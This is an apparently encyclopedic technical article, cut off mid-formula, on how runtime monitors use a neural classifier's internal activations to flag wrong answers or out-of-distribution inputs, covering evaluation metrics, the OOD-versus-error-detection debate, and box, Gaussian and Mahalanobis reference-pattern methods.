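# Reliability of monitors that use a neural network's internal activations to flag or override its classifications

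## What an internal-state monitor does and how its mistakes are counted

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs by kind of animal or film reviews into favorable and unfavorable. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to sort from labeled examples. They make mistakes, and often nothing in the answer shows that it is wrong. A runtime monitor is a second component that runs alongside the network and assesses whether each answer is reliable. The monitors covered here read the network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before giving an answer, and compare them with patterns stored from earlier data. If they don't match, the monitor raises an alarm, and some monitors also propose a different answer.

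Such a monitor has to work without the right answer, which nobody has at the moment of use. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, conclude that error detection in perception systems has to be indirect. A second sensor, a law of physics or a comparison of consecutive video frames can expose errors in any kind of program. Only neural networks offer the further option of reading the decision process itself.

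### From an input to an answer

A neural network is made of layers of small computing units called neurons. An image enters as a list of pixel values. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by weights learned in training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A very common one, ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. The list of numbers a layer produces for one input is that layer's activation vector. Early layers mostly respond to raw detail, while later layers respond to features closer to what the image shows.

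The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the answer. To report probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

probability of class i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

A classifier choosing among cat, dog and horse might produce logits of 5, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are about 148, 20 and 2.7, which give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, so the classifier answers "cat". The softmax confidence, the highest probability, is 86.7%. The logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, is 2.

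In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warned against reading a softmax probability such as 86.7% as the chance that the answer is right. Exponentials grow fast, so a modest lead in logits becomes a large lead in probability. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. For the 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues fed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a digit classifier, which labeled about 4,000 of them as digits with at least 95% confidence. Softmax cannot express "none of these" because the probabilities must add up to one. It also keeps only the differences between logits. Scores of 2, 0 and −2 give exactly the same probabilities as 5, 3 and 1, so the overall strength of the class scores is lost at the output. One reason to look inside the network is the hope that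 earlier layers still hold information the output has lost.

A monitor can take readings at any point in this chain. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts add-on monitors by whether they read the network's inputs, its internal layers, its outputs or other sensors. Many designs combine these sources. *TERMon* (2026), a monitor built for hardware, reads eight numbers. Two are the mean and spread of the input. Three come from internal layers and are the average activation and the share of zeros in an early layer, and the largest activation in a later layer. The last three come from the output and are the top probability, its lead over the runner-up, and the entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities spread. The monitor in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan,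 2026) takes readings at five depths of a large image network and feeds them to a much smaller network, which estimates the chance of an error. A probe is a simpler tool of this kind, a small classifier trained on activation vectors to read out one piece of information.

A monitor usually reduces its readings to a single score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for such monitors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) write the rule as alarm if S(x) ≥ λ, where S is the score for input x and λ is the threshold. The score and the threshold are separate design choices, and some of the measures below evaluate only the score.

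### Three different jobs

One job of a monitor is to flag out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. The clothing shown to the digit classifier is an example, and none of the classifier's possible answers is correct for it.

Flagging answers that are probably wrong is a different job from detecting unfamiliar inputs. A sloppy 4 that the network reads as a 9 is a familiar kind of input with a wrong answer, so even a flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss it. A blurred photograph of a dog may look like nothing in the training set, so the detector could flag it even if the network still calls it a dog. Hendrycks and Gimpel already treated the two as separate problems, but the labels in the literature don't always reflect the distinction. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical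 Machine Learning*, observe that many methods published as OOD detectors read the network's internal features or outputs, and that they differ from error detectors mainly in their purpose and in how researchers test them. A builder can therefore better judge a method's job by what researchers counted as a success when testing it than by its name.

The third job is to recommend another answer. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues built a monitor called SelfChecker that does this, described in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021). For each layer, SelfChecker finds the class whose training examples produced the most similar activations. In the paper's example, the network misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 1. The activations in the first of three hidden layers best match 1, but those in the second and third best match 6. Because most layers match 6 instead of the network's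 answer, SelfChecker can raise an alarm and recommend "6".

An override occurs when the surrounding system replaces the network's answer with the monitor's recommendation. Overriding carries more risk than only raising an alarm, because a false alarm can turn a right answer into a wrong one. It also assumes that one of the classes is correct, which is not true when a digit classifier is shown clothing. Ferreira and colleagues found that most monitoring studies cover only flagging. The attempts they describe to change the answer respond to adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to fool the network, and leave open whether the idea works for other kinds of failure.

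The field in its present form began with Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper. They used the simplest score available, softmax confidence, and showed that although it is inflated, it tends to be lower for wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs than for right answers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their baseline as still hard to beat. Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper also presented a detector that used hidden features as well, which outperformed softmax confidence on some tasks but not others. Monitors that compare a layer with stored patterns appeared from 2018. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka recorded which neurons of a late layer were on or off for each correctly classified training image, and issued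 a warning when a new input produced a combination not recorded for its class. Other groups stored typical values and distances, or the lowest and highest value of each neuron. SelfChecker added its recommendations in 2021.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images and gets 50 of them wrong. Its monitor raises 40 alarms, of which 30 fall on wrong answers.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
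|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Right answer | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that raise an alarm: 30 of 50, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of right answers that raise one: 10 of 950, or about 1.05%. Alarm precision is the share of alarms that are justified: 30 of 40, or 75%. (For a monitor of unfamiliar inputs, the rows become "unfamiliar" and "familiar" and the arithmetic stays the same.)

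One alarm in four is false even though the false alarm rate is only 1%, because the network's right answers outnumber its wrong ones by 19 to 1. Precision therefore depends on the network's accuracy as well as on the monitor. If the network made only 10 mistakes per 1,000 images and the monitor's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, the monitor would raise 6 justified alarms and about 10 false ones, and precision would drop to about 38%.

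Plain accuracy is nearly useless here, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out. A monitor that never raises an alarm is correct on 950 of the 1,000 images, or 95%, while the monitor in the table gets 97%.

Coverage is the share of inputs whose answers the system accepts, here 960 of 1,000, or 96%. Of those accepted answers, 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% to about 2.1%. Both numbers depend on the threshold. The AURC averages the error rate among accepted answers over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. For these 1,000 images, a score that ranks them at random would have an AURC of about 5%. A perfect score, which ranks all 50 wrong answers as the most suspicious, would still have an AURC of about 0.13%, because at full coverage the system accepts those errors too.

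The AUROC also needs no threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made of one wrong answer and one right one, in which the wrong answer has the more suspicious score. A value of 0.5 (50%) is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here the 50 wrong answers and 950 right ones make 47,500 pairs. The AUROC cannot be calculated from the table, because the alarms show only that 28,200 pairs are in the right order and 200 in the wrong order. The other 19,100 depend on scores that the table does not record. The same 40 alarms are therefore compatible with any AUROC from about 59% to 99.6%. If a paper reports only an AUROC, a builder cannot tell from it how many alarms to expect.

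For error detection with the softmax confidence alone, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured AUROCs of 97% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 (small color pictures in ten classes) and 87% on CIFAR-100 (the same with a hundred classes). A monitor of internal activations has to beat figures like these. Arunan reports 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2% for such a monitor on CIFAR-10, from three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so one of the three monitors did no better than chance. The softmax confidence scored 50.5% in the same experiment. That is so far below the 93% measured in 2016 that the advantage over it is probably due more to the set-up than to the use of internal activations.

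Safety engineers often report these counts as fractions of all inputs. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three such measures, called safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. In the simple version that Dario and colleagues use, the monitor in the table has a safety gain of 0.03 (30 errors caught per 1,000 inputs), a residual hazard of 0.02 (20 errors missed) and an availability cost of 0.01 (10 false alarms). Their monitor of internal features had a safety gain of 0.040 and an availability cost of 0.066 on images of airport runways, where the network erred on 20.2% of images. Its detection rate was therefore about 20% (0.040/0.202), its false alarm rate about 8% (0.066/0.798) and its alarm precision about 38% (0.040/0.106).

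Other papers leave out the detection rate, which can turn out to be low when calculated. With the strictest alarm setting that Cheng and colleagues tested on MNIST, the monitor flagged 0.6% of images, and the network had misclassified 31.66% of those. The network misclassified 1.19% of all images, so the monitor caught only about 16% of the errors.

### Which class counts as positive

Most papers use the terms "true positive rate" and "false positive rate", but they disagree on which cases count as positive. Ferreira and colleagues count a rejected invalid input as a true positive, so their true positive rate is the detection rate and their false positive rate is the false alarm rate.

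Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, did the opposite and counted familiar images as positive. Their main result is that the false positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images the detector lets through, fell from 34.7% to 4.3% at a true positive rate of 95%. This means that detection of unfamiliar images rose from 65.3% to 95.7%, with a false alarm rate of 5% in both cases. A reader who assumed the other convention would misread the starting point as 95% detection with a 34.7% false alarm rate.

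The convention for which inputs count as positive can change within a single project. *OpenOOD* (2022) treats familiar inputs as positive, and its successor, version 1.5, treats unfamiliar ones as positive. Even an explicit statement may not make clear which convention a paper follows. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, defines unfamiliar inputs as positive but measures its false positive rate at the point where 95% of the familiar data is correctly classified, which looks like a holdover from the older usage. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, defines the false positive rate as the share of unfamiliar inputs mistaken for familiar ones, which are missed detections, but then describes it as a propensity for false alarms.

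Swapping the positive and negative classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves the AUROC unchanged but changes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), another common summary. For the same MNIST detector, Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUPR of 100% with right answers as positive and 48% with wrong answers as positive. Random scores would get 98% and 1.7%, respectively, so the 48% is a much larger improvement over chance.

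The meaning of the widely used "false positive rate at 95%" depends on what the researchers fixed at 95%. If they set the monitor to accept 95% of familiar inputs, the false alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate is 100% minus the published figure. If they set it to flag 95% of unfamiliar inputs, the detection rate is 95% and the published figure is the false alarm rate.

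## Deciding whether to catch unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers

The same alarm can be correct or false, depending on whether the monitor is meant to catch unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers. An input is either familiar or unfamiliar, and the network's answer is either right or wrong, which makes four cases. The table shows what a flawless monitor of each kind would do in each case.

| Case | Example | OOD detector | Error detector |
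|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and right | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labeled "cat" | No alarm | No alarm |
| Familiar and wrong | An ordinary photograph of a frog, labeled "ship" | No alarm | Alarm |
| Unfamiliar yet right | A cat photograph brightened by a factor of four, still labeled "cat" | Alarm | No alarm |
| Unfamiliar and wrong | An X-ray of a knee, which a chest X-ray classifier labels as lung disease | Alarm | Alarm |

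The knee example comes from *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022), a study of a chest X-ray classifier. The cats and the frog are CIFAR-10 pictures from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). In that paper, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should catch wrong answers, whether or not the input is unfamiliar.

Guérin and colleagues call the detection of wrong answers out-of-model-scope detection. If f(x) is the network's answer to input x and Ω(x) is the true answer, the network's scope is the set of inputs for which f(x) = Ω(x), and an ideal monitor raises an alarm on every input outside that set. Retraining the network changes its scope, so earlier test results for the monitor no longer apply. Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), by contrast, depends only on the task and the training data.

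### New classes and changed conditions

An input can be unfamiliar because it shows something the network has no class for (semantic shift), or because it shows a known class under changed conditions, such as fog or a new camera (covariate shift). *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives an example of semantic shift from eye clinics. Software that screens photographs of the retina sometimes receives pictures of the outside of the eye, or even chest X-rays, and may still output a probability of disease. No answer to such a picture can be right, so an alarm is justified whether the monitor is meant to catch unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers.

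Many of a network's answers stay right when conditions change. The CIFAR-10 network that Guérin and colleagues tested classified 93.7% of the original pictures correctly, 80.4% at double brightness, 55.2% at triple and 37.9% at quadruple. The pictures don't become out-of-distribution (OOD) at any obvious brightness. If those at double brightness count as OOD, a perfect OOD detector discards about four right answers for every wrong one it catches at that brightness.

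The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues shows the same problem with a real detector. Their OOD monitor measures four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) without using the network's internal activations. It raises an alarm if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. In the heaviest simulated fog, the network still handled 70.7% of images correctly. The OOD monitor caught about 96% of the errors but also rejected about 94% of the right answers, so it rejected nearly every image. Their monitor of internal activations rejected only 13% of the right answers and caught 27% of the errors.

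On images with heavy noise, by contrast, the OOD monitor did better than the activation monitor. It rejected all the images, which seems reasonable given that the network failed on 81.6% of them. The activation monitor caught fewer than 6% of the errors. This is a worrying result for anyone building an activation monitor, because the monitor was weakest where the network failed most. Dario and colleagues suggest that whatever disturbs the network also affects a monitor tied to it. They recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and leaving the finer decisions to the activation monitor. On ordinary test images, these two monitors and a check of the aircraft's position together caught about half of the errors but also rejected about 39% of the right answers. They consider the current loss of availability too large for safety-critical use.

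It isn't always clear whether an input belongs to a new class or to a known class under changed conditions. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that learned to tell dogs from vehicles. A cat is a new class for it, unless the network really learned "animal", in which case the cat is just an unusual animal. *OpenMIBOOD* uses a network that recognizes Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans, and it groups CT scans of the same patients with the OOD data even though their correct labels are unchanged. CT shows the shrinkage of brain tissue less clearly, so the classifier was expected to be unreliable on those scans.

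### How far a perfect OOD detector falls short

Guérin and colleagues tested whether monitors that do well at OOD detection also do well at error detection. They paired each of three familiar datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with nine unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained the familiar test images after they had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial images. They tested each pairing on two network designs, a ResNet and a DenseNet, for a total of 54 scenarios.

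The first experiment simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known source dataset of each image, and measured the share of the network's errors it caught. In the 18 new-class scenarios, its alarm precision was 100%, because the network can't correctly classify an image from a class it never learned, but its median detection rate was below 93%. The errors it missed were all on familiar images. The detection rate was lower still for changed conditions and adversarial images, and precision also fell because the network had classified many of the rejected images correctly.

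The 7% miss rate depends on how many of the inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose a network errs on 6.3% of familiar images, the rate reported on CIFAR-10. If half of all inputs belong to new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 1% do, 10,000 inputs produce 100 new-class errors and about 624 familiar ones, and the same detector catches 14% of the total. Most deployed classifiers are probably closer to the second case, so the published figure overstates the share of their errors that OOD detection would catch.

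The second experiment compared six real monitors. Two use activations from the last layer before the logits. One of these measures how far the activations are from the nearest class average, scaled by how much they normally vary (the Mahalanobis distance). The other, Outside-the-Box, checks whether the activations fall within the ranges seen in training. The remaining four use the network's outputs: softmax confidence, the energy score (a combination of all the logits), and a version of each that first clips extreme activations (ReAct). Guérin and colleagues ran a statistical test on every pair of monitors across the 54 scenarios, once for OOD detection and once for error detection.

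The monitors ranked differently when the target was errors than when it was unfamiliar inputs. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest detection rate for errors but not for unfamiliar inputs, and ReAct's benefit was easiest to see when the target was errors. Guérin and colleagues conclude that the best OOD detector is not always the best error detector. They report pairwise tests but don't count the scenarios in which the winner changed, so the experiment shows that a builder can pick the wrong monitor from OOD results, but not how often. They also gave each monitor except Outside-the-Box, which needs no threshold, the one that best balanced detection rate and precision on the test data. This was generous, because nobody could choose thresholds that way in advance.

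A third experiment led Guérin and colleagues to exclude from the monitor's data the training images that the ResNet misclassified (127 of 50,000), because a monitor that stores activations from such images learns to treat errors as normal. This simple change raised the average detection rate of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%.

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, give a clearer case of the ranking turning over. They trained networks on breast ultrasound images without written annotations and used annotated images as the unfamiliar set. These are AUROCs for one of their networks:

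| Score | Finding annotated images | Finding wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 77.1% | 52.7% |
| Softmax confidence | 55.8% | 66.3% |

The distance score was much better at detecting the annotations, but its detection of mistakes was close to chance. On skin images with rulers, the gap in error detection was much smaller (62.1% against 64.0% for the same network design), so the size of the reversal depends on the task.

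*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect this by deriving the best possible rule for each target. To catch errors, a monitor should reject inputs whose most probable class has a low probability. To catch OOD inputs, it should reject those with a low ratio p(x|in)/p(x|out), meaning inputs that are rare in familiar data compared with unfamiliar data. No single score can follow both rules, because they disagree on some inputs. For example, the OOD rule accepts a sloppy 4 that could be read as a 9, because many people write 4s that way, while the error rule rejects it because the best guess has only about an even chance of being right.

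### The case for catching unfamiliar inputs anyway

A network may classify an unfamiliar input correctly by luck. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested for this by editing the rulers and annotations out of 478 images and running the networks again. Some diagnoses were correct only when the artifact was present. When they kept only the predictions with high softmax confidence, these lucky answers made up a larger share of the accepted unfamiliar images. In a test that counts only errors, accepting these answers would count as correct, even though accuracy could collapse if the link between annotations and diagnoses changed, for example at another hospital.

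This is a good objection to relying on error counts alone, but it doesn't justify an alarm on every unfamiliar input, since nothing suggests that the network recognized the brightened cat by accident. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a target that fits the objection better. Its monitor would discard an answer if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features that the final part of the network normally relies on, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident. The paper also uses the term "out-of-model-scope", but in a different sense from Guérin and colleagues.

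Another argument for OOD detection is that nobody has labels for future errors. A builder can measure the detection rate only on failures already collected, while the dangerous ones may come from conditions that no one thought of. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) state in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that the kinds of input a deployed network will meet are not known beforehand. Guérin and colleagues answer that anyone can compute a network's errors on existing labeled datasets, but those datasets cover only known conditions. OOD detection has the same limitation, because somebody has to choose the unfamiliar test data, and a detector that succeeds on one kind may not succeed on another.

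A detector of unfamiliar inputs may miss unforeseen inputs that greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Anthony and colleagues trained skin lesion classifiers on images without ink marks and tested 40 detection methods on images with them. Most methods detected red ink, which resembles the lesions, more easily than black, green or purple ink. Yet the classifiers lost 20 percentage points of accuracy on images with purple ink and 9 points on those with black. For the Mahalanobis distance, the loss of accuracy and the ease of detection were only weakly correlated across colors (r = 0.39).

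The argument from missing labels is strongest where data are scarce. OpenMIBOOD notes that privacy rules often keep medical training sets small, so a network may never learn to cope with a different scanner or with smoke during surgery. It argues that detecting such changes can be more effective than trying to make the network robust to them. This seems right as long as nobody has measured the network's accuracy on the new scanner.

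### Whether OOD detectors detect what they should

Guérin and colleagues found that even a perfect OOD detector would be insufficient. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on familiar classes can't be a reliable OOD detector. A distance score measures whether the activations are unusual, and a confidence score measures how strongly the network's output favors one class, but neither measures whether the input came from a different source than the training data.

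In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so their activations overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537. Scores based on the network's outputs failed for a different reason. Many familiar ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the network is justifiably uncertain about them, and output-based scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

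To estimate how much of the problem lies in the activations themselves, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real monitor can do. Even with the largest network they tried, pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on the hardest comparison. They treat this shortfall as irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear detector might still find a difference that a linear one misses. More important in practice, they found that restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most informative directions raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection of others worse, so a builder who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will appear can't choose the best directions in advance.

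To examine what the detectors respond to, Yang and colleagues assembled 31,807 images from 637 classes that are new to an ImageNet classifier. The images come from the same collection process as ImageNet, so little apart from the class differs. Recent detectors reacted more strongly to changed conditions than to these new classes. In one example, slightly zooming a photograph of an ostrich left the network's answer unchanged but moved the picture almost 40% down the ranking of two detectors' scores. Such a detector tends to flag unfamiliar inputs that the network classifies correctly, where an alarm is least useful for safety.

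Li and colleagues' arguments undermine the practice of testing an activation monitor on foreign datasets and treating the result as a measure of safety. The arguments don't show that activations are useless for detecting errors, though detecting errors is still difficult. Dario and colleagues point out that abnormal activations may come from a strange input or from the network misreading an ordinary one, and that the monitor can't tell which. They would therefore reserve the term OOD monitoring for methods that examine the input itself, and judge every monitor of activations or outputs by how well it detects wrong answers. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of alarm thresholds, had already adopted that standard.

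### Choosing by what follows an alarm

A builder who knows what will happen after an alarm can mostly settle whether the monitor should catch unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers. An alarm is justified if the action that follows it is right for that input.

If the system discards the answer and hands over to a person, a second sensor or a safe fallback, the monitor should aim to catch wrong answers, because discarding a correct answer, such as the one about the brightened cat, gains nothing. The test data should still include new classes and changed conditions in roughly the proportions expected in use, since the detection rate can vary from 94% to 14% depending on the mix.

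If the alarm sends inputs to people who collect examples of new classes, the monitor should target new-class inputs. If it sends a technician to clean the camera, the monitor should target changed conditions. In both cases, it hardly matters whether the network classified the input correctly. A simple "unfamiliar" label may be too coarse for these uses. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) observes that the appropriate intervention differs even between changes of the same general type. A noisy image may need denoising, which doesn't help with a picture of an unknown object.

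A monitor that replaces the classifier's answers needs both kinds of detection. A filter must first remove inputs from new classes, because every replacement answer for them would also be wrong. The monitor then has to catch wrong answers among the known classes. A simple filter may be enough for grossly irrelevant inputs. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* starts from the expectation that retinal photographs may be fairly easy to tell from other pictures because they are so standardized, and examines whether deep learning is worth its complexity for that task.

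When a hospital has a new scanner and no labeled images from it, it is sensible for the monitor to catch unfamiliar inputs at first, sending every image from that scanner to a person. Once those people's diagnoses provide enough labels to measure the network's accuracy on the new images, the hospital can switch the monitor to catching wrong answers or decide not to use the network for that scanner's images.

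## Storing reference patterns and comparing new activations with them

To set up this kind of monitor, a builder runs the trained network on labeled data, usually its own training set, records the activation vectors of one or more layers, and stores a summary of them as reference patterns. Methods differ in what they store and what they count as a match, and a method can't detect errors that show only in the information it discards.

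In a toy example, a layer has two neurons, and the network correctly classified three training images as "cat", with activation vectors (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 0). The network now answers "cat" for two new images, with vectors (2.5, 3) and (4, 1). In the first new vector, the second neuron's activation is three times its highest stored value. In the second, both values appear in the stored vectors, but never together.

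### On/off patterns

The 2018 monitor of Cheng and colleagues records a neuron as 1 if its value is above zero and as 0 otherwise. It raises an alarm if the resulting pattern isn't among those stored for the class the network has chosen.

The stored cat vectors give the patterns 10, 11 and 10. Both new vectors give 11, so neither raises an alarm. The monitor stores no magnitudes, so it can't detect that the second neuron is far too active.

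A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, so many ordinary images produce one that never came up in training. Cheng and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance γ. The Hamming distance H(p, q) is the number of positions in which two patterns differ, and the monitor accepts a pattern p if

min H(p, q) ≤ γ, taken over all stored patterns q of that class

The tolerance must be small compared with the number of neurons. With two neurons and a tolerance of 1, all four possible patterns pass, so the cat monitor never raises an alarm.

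On MNIST, Cheng and colleagues monitored the last hidden layer, which has 40 neurons. The detection and false alarm rates below follow from the alarm frequency, alarm precision and network error rate that they published:

| Tolerance | Images with an alarm | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 69% | 6.9% | 11% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 37% | 1.6% | 22% |
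| 2 | 0.60% | 16% | 0.4% | 32% |

Each step of tolerance removes about three quarters of the false alarms, but also about half of the detected errors.

The second test used GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The monitor covered only the stop sign and tracked 21 of the layer's 84 neurons. The published percentages are consistent with a test on 240 images. If so, 79 images raised an alarm at tolerance 0, and the network had misclassified 8 of them. At tolerance 3, 11 images raised an alarm, and 6 of them were misclassified. Raising the tolerance would then have cut false alarms from 71 to 5 while missing two more errors, a much better trade-off than on MNIST. But the precision of 54.54% at tolerance 3 would be based on only 11 alarms for a single class.

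### Boxes

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, kept the magnitudes. For each class, their monitor stores the lowest value l_i and the highest value u_i that each neuron i reached on correctly classified training images. It accepts a new activation vector v if

l_i ≤ v_i ≤ u_i for every neuron i

These limits form a box around the stored vectors. The cat box runs from 2 to 4 for the first neuron and from 0 to 1 for the second. The vector (2.5, 3) falls outside the box, so the monitor raises an alarm. The vector (4, 1) passes because it is at a corner of the box, although no stored vector is there. Such empty corners are the main weakness of boxes, and the number of corners doubles with every added neuron.

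Henzinger and colleagues reduce the empty space by grouping the stored vectors of a class into clusters of similar ones and drawing a box around each cluster. They use k-means, an algorithm that tries to minimize the total squared distance between vectors and their cluster's average. They add clusters until the relative improvement in this total falls below a chosen limit, τ.

Clustering doesn't always settle the doubtful cases. The three cat vectors can be split into two clusters in two equally good ways. The vector (4, 1) falls outside both boxes if (2, 0) and (3, 1) are grouped together, but inside a box if (3, 1) and (4, 0) are. With three clusters, each box shrinks to a single point, and the monitor flags every new vector that isn't an exact copy of one of the three.

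Checking a vector against a box gives a yes-or-no result, but a builder can turn it into a score by calculating how much the box would have to grow to include the vector. The cat box would have to become five times as large to include (2.5, 3). Henzinger and colleagues also tried tighter shapes called octagons, which add limits on the sums and differences of each pair of neurons. An octagon would reject (4, 1) because its values add up to 5, while those of the stored vectors add up to at most 4. On MNIST, though, plain boxes in four layers detected more and raised fewer false alarms than octagons in one layer, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

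In their main experiments, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in each of four datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB) and treated the rest as new. An alarm counted as correct whenever the network misclassified an input, even one from a class it was trained on. Their boxes clearly outperformed softmax thresholds when the network had been trained on only a few of the classes. GTSRB has fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few to fill out the boxes, so they used coarser clusters there and enlarged every box by 10%.

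A box monitor never raises an alarm on a correctly classified image that was used to build it, and more training data can only enlarge the boxes. False alarms on familiar images are therefore partly a sign of too little data. The drawback is that a single extreme training image permanently widens the box.

### Gaussian ranges

*Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that stores the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's values for each class, instead of the extremes. Each neuron whose value lies between μ − kσ and μ + kσ counts as a vote for accepting the network's answer, and the monitor raises an alarm if there are too few votes. The factor k is about 2, because about 95% of the values in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution lie within two standard deviations of the mean.

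For the cat vectors, the first neuron has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.82, and the second has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47. With k = 2, the first neuron's range runs from 1.37 to 4.63 and the second's from −0.61 to 1.28. The vector (2.5, 3) gets one vote out of two because only its first value is in range, and (4, 1) gets both.

Requiring every neuron to be in range would not work in a large layer. If 40 neurons each had an independent 95% chance of being in range, all of them would be in range for only 13% of ordinary images. Real neurons are not independent, but Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, confirm that they are rarely all in range at once. The paper also drops the separate ranges for each class, because a street scene can contain objects of different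 classes.

In the 2021 paper, Hashemi and colleagues compared the Gaussian ranges with boxes, adjusting the voting threshold in each experiment until a similar share of each monitor's alarms were false. The Gaussian ranges then detected about as many new-class images as the boxes, or more, and clearly more on CIFAR-10. This is a little surprising, since the Gaussian method ignores all relations between neurons. Hashemi and colleagues still considered both monitors' occasional low detection rates and high false alarm rates a problem for industrial use.

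The values of many neurons don't follow a Gaussian distribution. In the toy example, the second neuron's range extends below zero, but a ReLU neuron's output is never negative, so the lower limit has no effect. In the 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues object to assuming a Gaussian distribution and recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but guarantees only that at most 1/k² of the values lie k or more standard deviations from the mean. To be sure of including 95% of the values, a builder would need a range of about 4.5 standard deviations on each side instead of 2, and the wider range would miss more errors.

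In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) combined the Gaussian ranges with the clustering used for boxes. They tested how well the combination detects wrong answers on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with the threshold set so that 90% of right answers raised no alarm. Clustering improved detection when each neuron had its own range, but worsened it when a Gaussian was fitted to all neurons jointly. This is probably because fitting a joint Gaussian requires estimating how every pair of neurons varies together, which takes a lot of data, and clustering leaves less data for each estimate. The 10% false alarm rate is also high. If the network errs on 5% of images, alarm precision can't exceed about 34%, even if the monitor catches every error.

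### Mahalanobis distance

A joint Gaussian leads to the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced as a monitoring score. Their monitor stores the average activation vector μ_c of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together. The matrix records how much each neuron varies around its class average and how much each pair of neurons varies together. The squared distance of a new vector v from class c is

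d²(v, c) = (v − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_c)

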